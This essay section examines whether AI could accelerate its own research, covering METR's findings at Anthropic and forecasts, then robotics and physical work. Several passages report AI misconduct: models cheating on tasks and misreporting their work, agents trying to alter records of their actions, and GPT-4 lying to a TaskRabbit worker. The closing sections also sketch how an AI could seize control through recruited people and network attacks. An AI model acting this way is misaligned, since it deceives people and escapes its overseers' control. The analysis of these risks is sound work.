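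The AI workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. That works out to the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models. It also assumes that OpenAI would use all its computing power for running models on research, leaving none for customers.

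### How much of the research AI does now

Anthropic reports that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second measure is more relevant to the feedback loop, because a researcher who decides what to build and has an AI write all the code is still doing a lot of the research.

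Anthropic's staff also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. At METR, Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research this implies. The increase must be less than eightfold, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose, for illustration, that coding accounts for a third of research output, in the sense that output rises with the cube root of the amount of code. If everything else stays the same, eight times the code gives twice the output. Kwa tried several standard economic models, and the estimated gain from coding agents was more than twofold in all of them.

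Kwa's argument assumes that each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that code has not become wordier. If an AI writes ten lines where a person would have written five, the gain is smaller than the line count suggests. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

AI is also getting better at deciding what to do next in research. Anthropic compared its models' decisions with those of its researchers, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. An automated system has also come up with ideas, run experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, although workshops can have lower standards than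 main conferences.

Models often beat people at optimisation problems, such as making code run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But models do poorly on complex debugging, and GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Models also sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport what they have done, so people have to check their work.

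### Returns to research effort

Even if AI did all the research, progress would not necessarily accelerate, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first. Economists have found that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it took more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate. For progress to accelerate, the AI workforce would have to grow faster than the problems get harder.

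Economists measure the returns to research effort with a number called r. In AI, r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency here means how much AI work a company can get from a fixed stock of chips. If r is 0.7, doing as much research again as everyone has ever done yields only 0.7 of a doubling in efficiency.

It follows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If twice as many AI researchers also get twice as much done, without duplicating one another's work, then:

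time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

When r is below 1, the problems get harder faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. When r is 1, progress continues at a steady pace. When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. The table shows the difference this makes over ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement) if the first takes six months.

| r | Research for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
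|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 7 years | 27 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 3 weeks | 2.2 years |

Chan and colleagues report that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Progress would accelerate at those values, but the estimates are very uncertain. Their 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and the first two include values at which progress would slow down.

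Chan and colleagues then apply the central estimates to the current pace, at which software improvements double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If AI did all the research and nothing else limited progress, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

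The averages they use imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which is odd because they also warn that additional researchers may duplicate one another's work. With the same r but without this extra gain, reaching ten times today's pace would take about 23 months instead of 17. But starting from today's pace may be too cautious if full automation suddenly adds millions of researchers.

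The historical estimates of r could easily be wrong. AI companies were buying far more chips each year while researchers were improving the software, so some of the progress credited to software may have depended on the extra chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains otherwise. If the number of chips stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical estimates suggest.

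Other errors bias the estimates in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out better tools for a model to use and improvements made after its initial training. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, although one genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. Ho and Whitfill counted researchers by who had published papers in each subfield, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work helped.

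Finally, economists have tested these models on industries that grow by a few percent a year. At r = 1.5, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 29 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

### Chips, data and slow tasks

The formula also leaves out everything research needs besides researchers. The most disputed of these is computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments, and the rest into the final training runs of its models. If millions of AI researchers had to share the same chips, most of them might spend their time waiting.

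How serious this would be depends on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests, and AI might get better at this. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, but their findings were inconclusive.

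A related problem is that some algorithms pay off only at large scale. One study found that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training had been worth about 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 times a year for the largest. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

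If T stays at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. After that, better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more chips. Another possible explanation of the finding is less discouraging: researchers may have produced algorithms that suit large scale because their companies were scaling up, and they might find other kinds if chips ran short.

Data may also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome this by training models on their own successful attempts. AI research suits this method because a computer can often measure whether a change made training more efficient. In biology, the equivalent measurement may take weeks in a laboratory.

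Tasks that only people can do would also limit the speed-up. If a project takes people ten weeks and AI can do nine weeks' worth of it instantly, the project still takes one week, so the speed-up is at most tenfold. In a 2026 paper, the economist Tom Davidson and others found that an explosion remains possible in principle if automation spreads quickly enough through both hardware and software research. But there is no good data on which tasks will resist automation.

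Training a leading model can take three months or more. If each generation had to finish training before it could help with the next, there could be at most about four generations a year, however clever the AI researchers were. Companies might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training, or shorten it with more efficient training methods, but nobody knows how much these approaches could speed up progress.

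### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because diminishing returns or a bottleneck could prevent one even if AI did all the research. They ask whether the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if a company adds no more people or chips.

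They answer in terms of elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. In its simplest form, their condition multiplies three of them:

return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is similar to r, but it covers chips as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the resources devoted to research have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability gains in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Across past models, a doubling of training compute has been associated with about 4.5 extra points, and they assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

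There is almost no direct evidence about how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, but one can calculate how large the gain would need to be just to keep up with the increasing difficulty of research. Research productivity would need to rise by about 15% for each point on the index. At that rate, the 4.5 points gained from a doubling of efficiency would roughly double research effort.

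They then roughly estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, each doubling of efficiency increases research effort by a little under half, so without more people or chips the next doubling would take about 35% longer.

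Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet. The fourfold gain is self-reported and very likely too high, and a smaller gain would strengthen their conclusion. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of ten times a year for the whole process of building a model. If that is right and research resources still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below their estimate of the actual gain. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers matter. AI companies have most of those numbers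 but haven't published them. For example, no company publishes the share of its research budget that it spends on running AI agents.

In another, financial loop, more capable AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which help to produce even more capable AI. This loop is slower than the software loop because someone has to build the data centres, but it could keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not. It could also run out of money or meet political resistance. At least 20 American data centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

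### A runaway in research skill only

AI could become much better at AI research without improving as quickly at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, meaning skill at improving algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research for an acceleration to sustain itself, so the acceleration could happen in narrow capability alone.

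Broad capability will also accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving it at about the same rate, and they may not. An AI might learn to optimise training code from exercises that a computer can check, but learning to run a hospital department takes data that only hospitals can provide. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, and expect it to include mathematics, games and software. AI might then solve old mathematical problems in quick succession while making slow progress in messier work.

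AI may also be able to improve only some of the algorithms used to build a model, which could cause a brief growth spurt. Suppose that training consists of two processes that each cost $50 million, and that AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, so training is nearly twice as efficient. Making the cheaper process free would save only another $500,000, and any larger saving would require improving the other process. Some algorithms also have little room to improve. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, for example, can get at most twice as fast.

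Narrow progress could still lead to broad progress. A system that optimizes only for benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn new skills from very few examples, the ability Chollet considers central to intelligence. Faster improvement in research skill alone would not be superintelligence, but it could produce the discovery that leads to it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

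The most direct evidence that the loop has started comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the investigation from 12 August to 29 October. They did about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

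METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

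The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4 times. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later period look fast.

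METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses that this is very uncertain. By that estimate, Anthropic would now be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, rather than 1.9 times, if it had no help from AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

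Other spending is still a possible explanation, because a company can also speed up its research by buying more computing power for experiments, hiring more people, paying for better data or running more AI agents. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If Anthropic has done something similar, part of the gain that METR attributes to AI comes from an increase in AI labour too large to repeat every six months. METR saw data on staff, experiments and spending on AI agents, but readers can't check how it weighed them because of Anthropic's redactions.

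Progress at twice the earlier rate also doesn't show that the loop is self-sustaining. A self-sustaining loop would keep speeding up progress without more people or chips, but Anthropic kept adding both. AI could have doubled the pace once and then run into the limits that Chan and colleagues describe. METR looked for limits on algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence of any that would stop progress in the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about them several times during the investigation and is not confident in this conclusion.

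The interviews suggest that people still do the most important work. KSL, an American news site, quotes METR as writing that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this could change soon.

Staff also gave much larger estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had said about Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who finishes in an hour may still wait a day for an experiment. The technical workers METR (2026)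 surveyed in the spring gave far lower estimates. Looking back, they thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

### Anthropic's own account

In May, METR (2026) had already found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a staff survey that had problems with sample size and framing. The report also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

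In its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

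Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agrees with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially valuable and could help other companies go faster, which would make the risks worse. This concern is reasonable if the feedback loop is as strong as METR fears, but in that case the redactions also withhold the evidence the public most needs.

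McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out what it must do as its models become more dangerous. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Zvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### What researchers expect

According to Zvi, METR's findings surprised its own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Forecasts made before the report may therefore be too cautious, although some already gave early dates.

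According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI might match human researchers at months-long projects in under a decade if trends held. A year later, Chan and colleagues extended the faster trend in METR's time horizons since 2024 and projected that AI would automate such projects in mid-2028.

| Who | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas Kwa, METR | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032 |
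| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor unaided |
| Chan and colleagues | September 2026 | AI does months-long research projects by mid-2028, if recent trends continue |
| Benjamin Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year, if recent trends continue |

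Kwa's date comes from a simple model with eight parameters, which METR's *Notes* lists among its rough and speculative work. Todd's comes from extrapolating a share that rose from 1% to 26% in a few months. Such shares often rise quickly in the middle and slowly at the end, because the last tasks are the hardest to automate, so extrapolation is a poor way to predict when this one will reach 100%. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, can see evidence that outsiders can't, but his company benefits if investors believe him.

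All four forecasts are about automation, and none directly predicts an intelligence explosion. Someone could accept the earliest date and still expect progress to slow afterwards if they think r is below 1 or that experiments will need many more chips.

### Less time to prepare

If AI does speed up AI research, the deadline for starting work on safeguards also moves earlier. Suppose someone expects superintelligence in 2045 and thinks safeguards take 15 years, so work must start by 2030. If automated research brings the arrival forward to 2035, the work should have started in 2020. This person would learn of the change only once the acceleration was under way, when fewer than 15 years remained.

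AI might shorten the lead time too, because the same systems could work on safety research. But it would speed up some kinds of preparation much more than others. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI could help people design both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject each person. In cybersecurity, AI could speed up both attack and defence, though a company's staff may still take time to approve and install a fix. Passing a law or negotiating a treaty still takes about as long as the people involved need to agree.

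Automating research could also make each stage of it more dangerous. People who no longer do the research have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend could then pass those goals on by tampering with its successor's training. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already tried to alter records of their actions, though they had no successor to protect. Chan and colleagues also worry that a company or government a few months ahead of its rivals, normally a modest advantage, might become impossible to hold in check if it made years' worth of progress in those months.

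They accept that none of this is certain. AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give people time to respond. Even an AI that surpassed people at every mental task might not transform technology quickly, because it would still have to wait for laboratory experiments, specialised materials and regulators.

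## Robots and physical work

Two separate claims connect robots with superintelligence risk. The first is that progress in robotics shows progress toward general intelligence. The second is that robots would give a dangerous AI the means to act on the physical world, or even to do without people. Even a superintelligence would need a person or a machine to replace a burnt-out transformer, and today people do nearly all such work. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, a robot arm that repeats the same weld all day is not a sign of general intelligence, but a superintelligent system could still use a million of them.

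### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers or take an intelligence test about as well as an adult, but could not match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Moravec's paradox is this tendency for tasks that are hard for people to be easy for machines, and the reverse. He explained that animals evolved the ability to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, and that people use it without noticing how much work their brains are doing. Abstract reasoning is much more recent. It feels difficult because people are not very good at it, and it may need comparatively little computation.

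Good reasoned in much the same way in 1962, when he guessed that building a machine with the mind of a small lizard would be the hard part, and that going from there to a machine with Newton's mind would take little more work. He expected engineers to build the lizard-level machine first, but AI systems now write software and prove theorems while robots are still unreliable in unfamiliar kitchens.

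Slow progress in robotics is therefore poor evidence that machines are far from human-level reasoning. General intelligence, as defined here, covers mental tasks, and a system could have it without being able to tie a shoelace. The paradox is also only an observation about which problems researchers solved first, and it could stop being true. In December 2025, Physical Intelligence, a company that builds AI models for robots, challenged the paradox with a set of difficult tasks it called the Robot Olympics, which included making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out. The company solved a series of such tasks by giving its latest model extra training for them.

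### How a robot learns from recordings

Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that these arms could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great cost. Newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs movements.

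In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe how Physical Intelligence trained one. They started with a Google model that had already learned to connect pictures with words. They then trained it on recordings of many kinds of robot at work, often with a person steering by remote control. Each moment of a recording includes the views from the robot's cameras, the positions of its joints and the movement that came next. Training adjusts the model so that the movements that actually followed become as probable as possible:

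maximise the average of log P(next movements | recent images, joint positions, instructions)

The model predicts 50 small movements at a time, which cover one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and then the model predicts again from the latest camera images.

A model that learns to imitate recordings will also imitate the clumsy ones. Ai and colleagues therefore label the recordings with the robot's speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, its instructions ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. The model can then learn from failed attempts without repeating them, so the company can use far more of its data. The model also trains on videos of people doing chores. It matched or nearly matched earlier models the company had trained separately for jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso.

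### Unfamiliar kitchens and objects

A video of a robot doing housework shows little about how well the robot would do in another house. When Physical Intelligence introduced an earlier model, π0.5, it acknowledged that impressive demonstrations usually take place in a single environment, and that the robot has often been trained on data from the same scene.

For π0.7, Ai and colleagues tested the robot in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data, giving it sequences of three to six instructions, such as tidying things away or wiping up a spill. The model did much better than its two predecessors. Physical Intelligence's announcement, also titled *π0.7* (2026), describes a harder test, in which the robot had to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company had not recorded any demonstrations of this task. It later searched the training data and found only two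 recordings of its own robots pushing an air fryer's basket shut or moving it, and some from a public collection. With only a one-line instruction, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

The company also had the model fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms for which it had no folding data. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* puts the success rate at 80%. People with an average of 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely did equally well on their first attempts with those arms.

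Other laboratories have measured how much their robots' performance drops when the surroundings change. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tests a model called VLAct on long tasks and gives credit for each step completed. *DAM-VLA* (2026) tests the DAM-VLA model and an older one, CogACT, on picking up and placing objects, first in familiar conditions and then with new objects, backgrounds and clutter. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) is a low-cost set of tests that other laboratories can reproduce. It covers seven models, including ACT, which has a simpler design.

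| Model | Task | Familiar conditions | Unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAct | Long tasks, scored by steps completed | 86.6% (clearing a table) | 82.5% |
| DAM-VLA | Picking up and placing objects | 91.4% | 82.2% |
| CogACT | The same | 65.7% | 60.0% |
| ACT | Simple household tasks | 18% | 8% |

The teams chose their own tasks, so the rows are not comparable. VLAct got only ten attempts at each task, and its 82.5% is the share of steps completed, not of jobs completed. It is more useful to compare the two columns. *Rethinking the Practicality of Vision-language-action Model* (2026) found that scores for ACT and another small model fell almost to zero when the background changed and extra objects appeared. Scores for VLAct and DAM-VLA fell much less, which suggests that they had learned something that applies beyond one scene.

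Robots are still far from being reliable helpers. A robot that places one object correctly 82% of the time has about a 14% chance of placing ten in a row correctly, unless it can detect its mistakes and try again.

These results count as progress toward broader ability, but they are not entirely separate from progress in language models. Robots have improved partly because their developers start from models that learned about the world from internet text and pictures.

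### Touch, and a shortage of data

Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, criticized this approach in a September 2025 essay, "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity". He argued that robots will not learn to use their hands by watching videos of people, because videos do not record what people feel. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks described an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips could see well but fumbled with a match and took several times as long as usual to light it. He argued that speech recognition and language models succeeded because engineers had large amounts of the right kind of data, and that nobody has a comparable collection for touch. Brooks also runs a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial interest in doubting humanoids.

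Binder takes the opposite view, that robots are limited by their controllers rather than their hardware. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate with them. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such simple tools, robots must lack a good enough controller.

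This is a good reply to the claim that dexterity is impossible without a sensitive hand, but a weaker one to Brooks's point about learning, because the amputee and the surgeon already have a lifetime of experience of how objects behave. The T-shirt test supports both sides a little. The model did as well as experienced people using the same arms and cameras, so its control was not the obvious weakness. But the people also failed about one time in five, which may mean that the arms make the job hard or that the people needed more practice.

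In *Science Robotics* in August 2025, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He called the shortfall in robot data relative to this text a "100,000-year data gap". A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Fifteen trillion tokens is about 11 trillion words, which would take roughly 90,000 years to read at 240 words a minute without sleep.

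The largest collections of robot data are much smaller, but they are growing. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI reported that it had 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that pace it would take about 1,700 years to reach 100,000 years of recordings. If the pace doubled every year, it would take about 11 years.

Some roboticists hope to fill the data gap with simulation or videos of people. Goldberg doubts that either will teach robots to work with their hands. Simulation has helped robots learn to walk and do acrobatics, but it does not reproduce the contact between fingers and objects well enough, and it is hard to recover exact three-dimensional movements from video. He would rather use conventional engineering to make robots good enough to sell, then collect data while they work. A fleet of 100,000 robots working day and night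 would record 100,000 years of experience in one year.

Robots may not need that much data. The comparison with text assumes that they will learn as inefficiently as language models do, and π0.7 already gets much of its knowledge from other sources. The gap would hardly matter for an AI that learned as efficiently as a child, which is the kind of efficiency Chollet tries to measure. Goldberg's estimate is therefore better evidence about today's methods than about how long robots must take.

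### How many robots there are

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (24 September 2026) that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. China accounted for 354,000 of them. The total in use has more than doubled in seven years, and IFR expects installations to reach 806,000 a year in 2029. This growth is steady but much slower than in AI, where METR's time horizon has recently doubled every few months.

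IFR's *Press Releases* (2026) reports almost 250,000 professional service robots, such as delivery carts in hospitals and warehouses. It puts the world average at 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea has 1,066, or about one for every nine employees.

Humanoids are a tiny share of robots. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the IFR's first count of them, about 7,000 sold in 2025, compared with 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024. Other counts are much higher. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) reports more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. *China's H1 humanoid robot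 shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a Chinese industry committee's claim that China alone shipped more than 40,000 in the same period.

| Count | Period | Humanoids | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR, in The Straits Times | 2025 | about 7,000 | Sales for industrial and professional use |
| Denain and Rivière | 2025 | about 16,000 | World production |
| Yu | January to June 2026 | over 22,000 | Shipments |
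| Chinese industry committee, in Tao and Zhang | January to June 2026 | over 40,000 | Shipments from China |

The figures probably vary because people disagree about what to count. IFR counts a robot only if it looks human and operates autonomously in places designed for people, although it need not have legs. It excludes consumer and military models. A count that includes child-sized robots for hobbyists, or machines that a person steers, will be higher. Shipments can also exceed sales, because a manufacturer may ship robots to a dealer or to its own data-collection centre. The highest figure comes from a committee that exists to promote the industry.

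None of these counts measures how much work the robots do. Susanne Bieller, IFR's secretary general, told Reuters that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that used them to generate training data. Carmakers were running trials with a handful or a few dozen per plant. A shipment figure cannot support the Chinese committee's description of "routine deployment". One of the more useful machines that Tao and Zhang saw at a Beijing trade fair was a non-humanoid robot that climbs storage tanks with magnets. Its maker says it inspects in four days what takes workers at least 15.

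### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best available guide to how long a robot can take to go from an impressive demonstration to ordinary use. In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan whose computer did 98% of the steering, while they worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million robotaxis by the following year. Waymo, Google's sister company, began offering the public rides without safety drivers in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

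The last 2% took so long because of the long tail, the many situations that are each very rare but together quite common. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of strange event, and a car meets each kind once in ten million miles. It then meets some strange event every 10,000 miles, which is less than a year's driving for many people. If engineers solve 900 kinds, the car still meets one of the other 100 every 100,000 miles, and the engineers may have to drive millions of miles to see each of those once.

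Proving that a car is safe takes a long time too. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents' worth of deaths per 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least that safe:

miles needed = −ln(0.05) ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

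Waymo reported in February 2026 that its driverless taxi business was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu's service reached 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo's own analysis of 127 million driverless miles found that its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. But Americans drive that far in about 20 minutes, and unusual situations still cause failures. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent its remote staff so many requests for confirmation that the staff fell behind. Cars stopped in the road, and Waymo suspended the service.

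Self-driving cars took 25 years to go from a striking demonstration to a limited public service. If household robots took as long, they would arrive around 2050. They could come sooner, because dropping a plate is much less serious than killing a pedestrian, so companies can put robots to work while they are still imperfect. The history of self-driving cars is a good reason to distrust predictions of when robots will be useful if they are based on a video.

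Slow progress in robotics gives much less reason to expect superintelligence to be late than to expect the automation of physical work to be late. Waymo's cars learned to drive safely without becoming generally intelligent, and language models learned to write software while the cars were still learning to handle unusual junctions. People who wait for robots to automate physical work before worrying about superintelligence may be watching the slowest part of the field. An AI could also be dangerous without meeting a safety regulator's standards.

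### Whether an AI could use people instead

Robots matter less to superintelligence risk if an AI can get people to do its physical work. Executives and generals rarely carry out their own orders, and a remote employee may never meet the person who pays them.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a 2023 test in which the model got a worker on the errand website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers gave the model a lot of help, including operating the website for it. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in the company's office. Claude chose the stock and set the prices, and people filled the shelves when it asked. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts.

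These cases show that people will do physical jobs for an AI, but both jobs were small and harmless. A plan to seize control would need many people over a long time, and some would become suspicious, demand more money or call the police. An AI could reduce that risk by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces. It could also attack equipment through computer networks, or recruit people who know what they are helping and want it to succeed. Human conspirators have used all these methods, so a lack of robots is little protection against an AI that plans better than they do.

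Humanoids are also a small fraction of the machines an AI could use without a human operator. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made 16 million drones in 2025, a thousand times the number of humanoids they made.

### Running power plants and chip factories

An AI that got rid of people, or lost their cooperation, would have to maintain its own hardware. The chips themselves would last for some time. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year, and half would still have been working after seven years.

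Electricity would run out much sooner. Gas power stations depend on a continuous supply through pipelines, nuclear reactors need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, and storms bring down power lines that crews have to repair. An AI could prepare by securing a few well-supplied sites, but in the long run it would also need new chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, employs more than 80,000 people. It depends on printing machines from the Dutch company ASML, each with more than 100,000 parts from suppliers in many countries.

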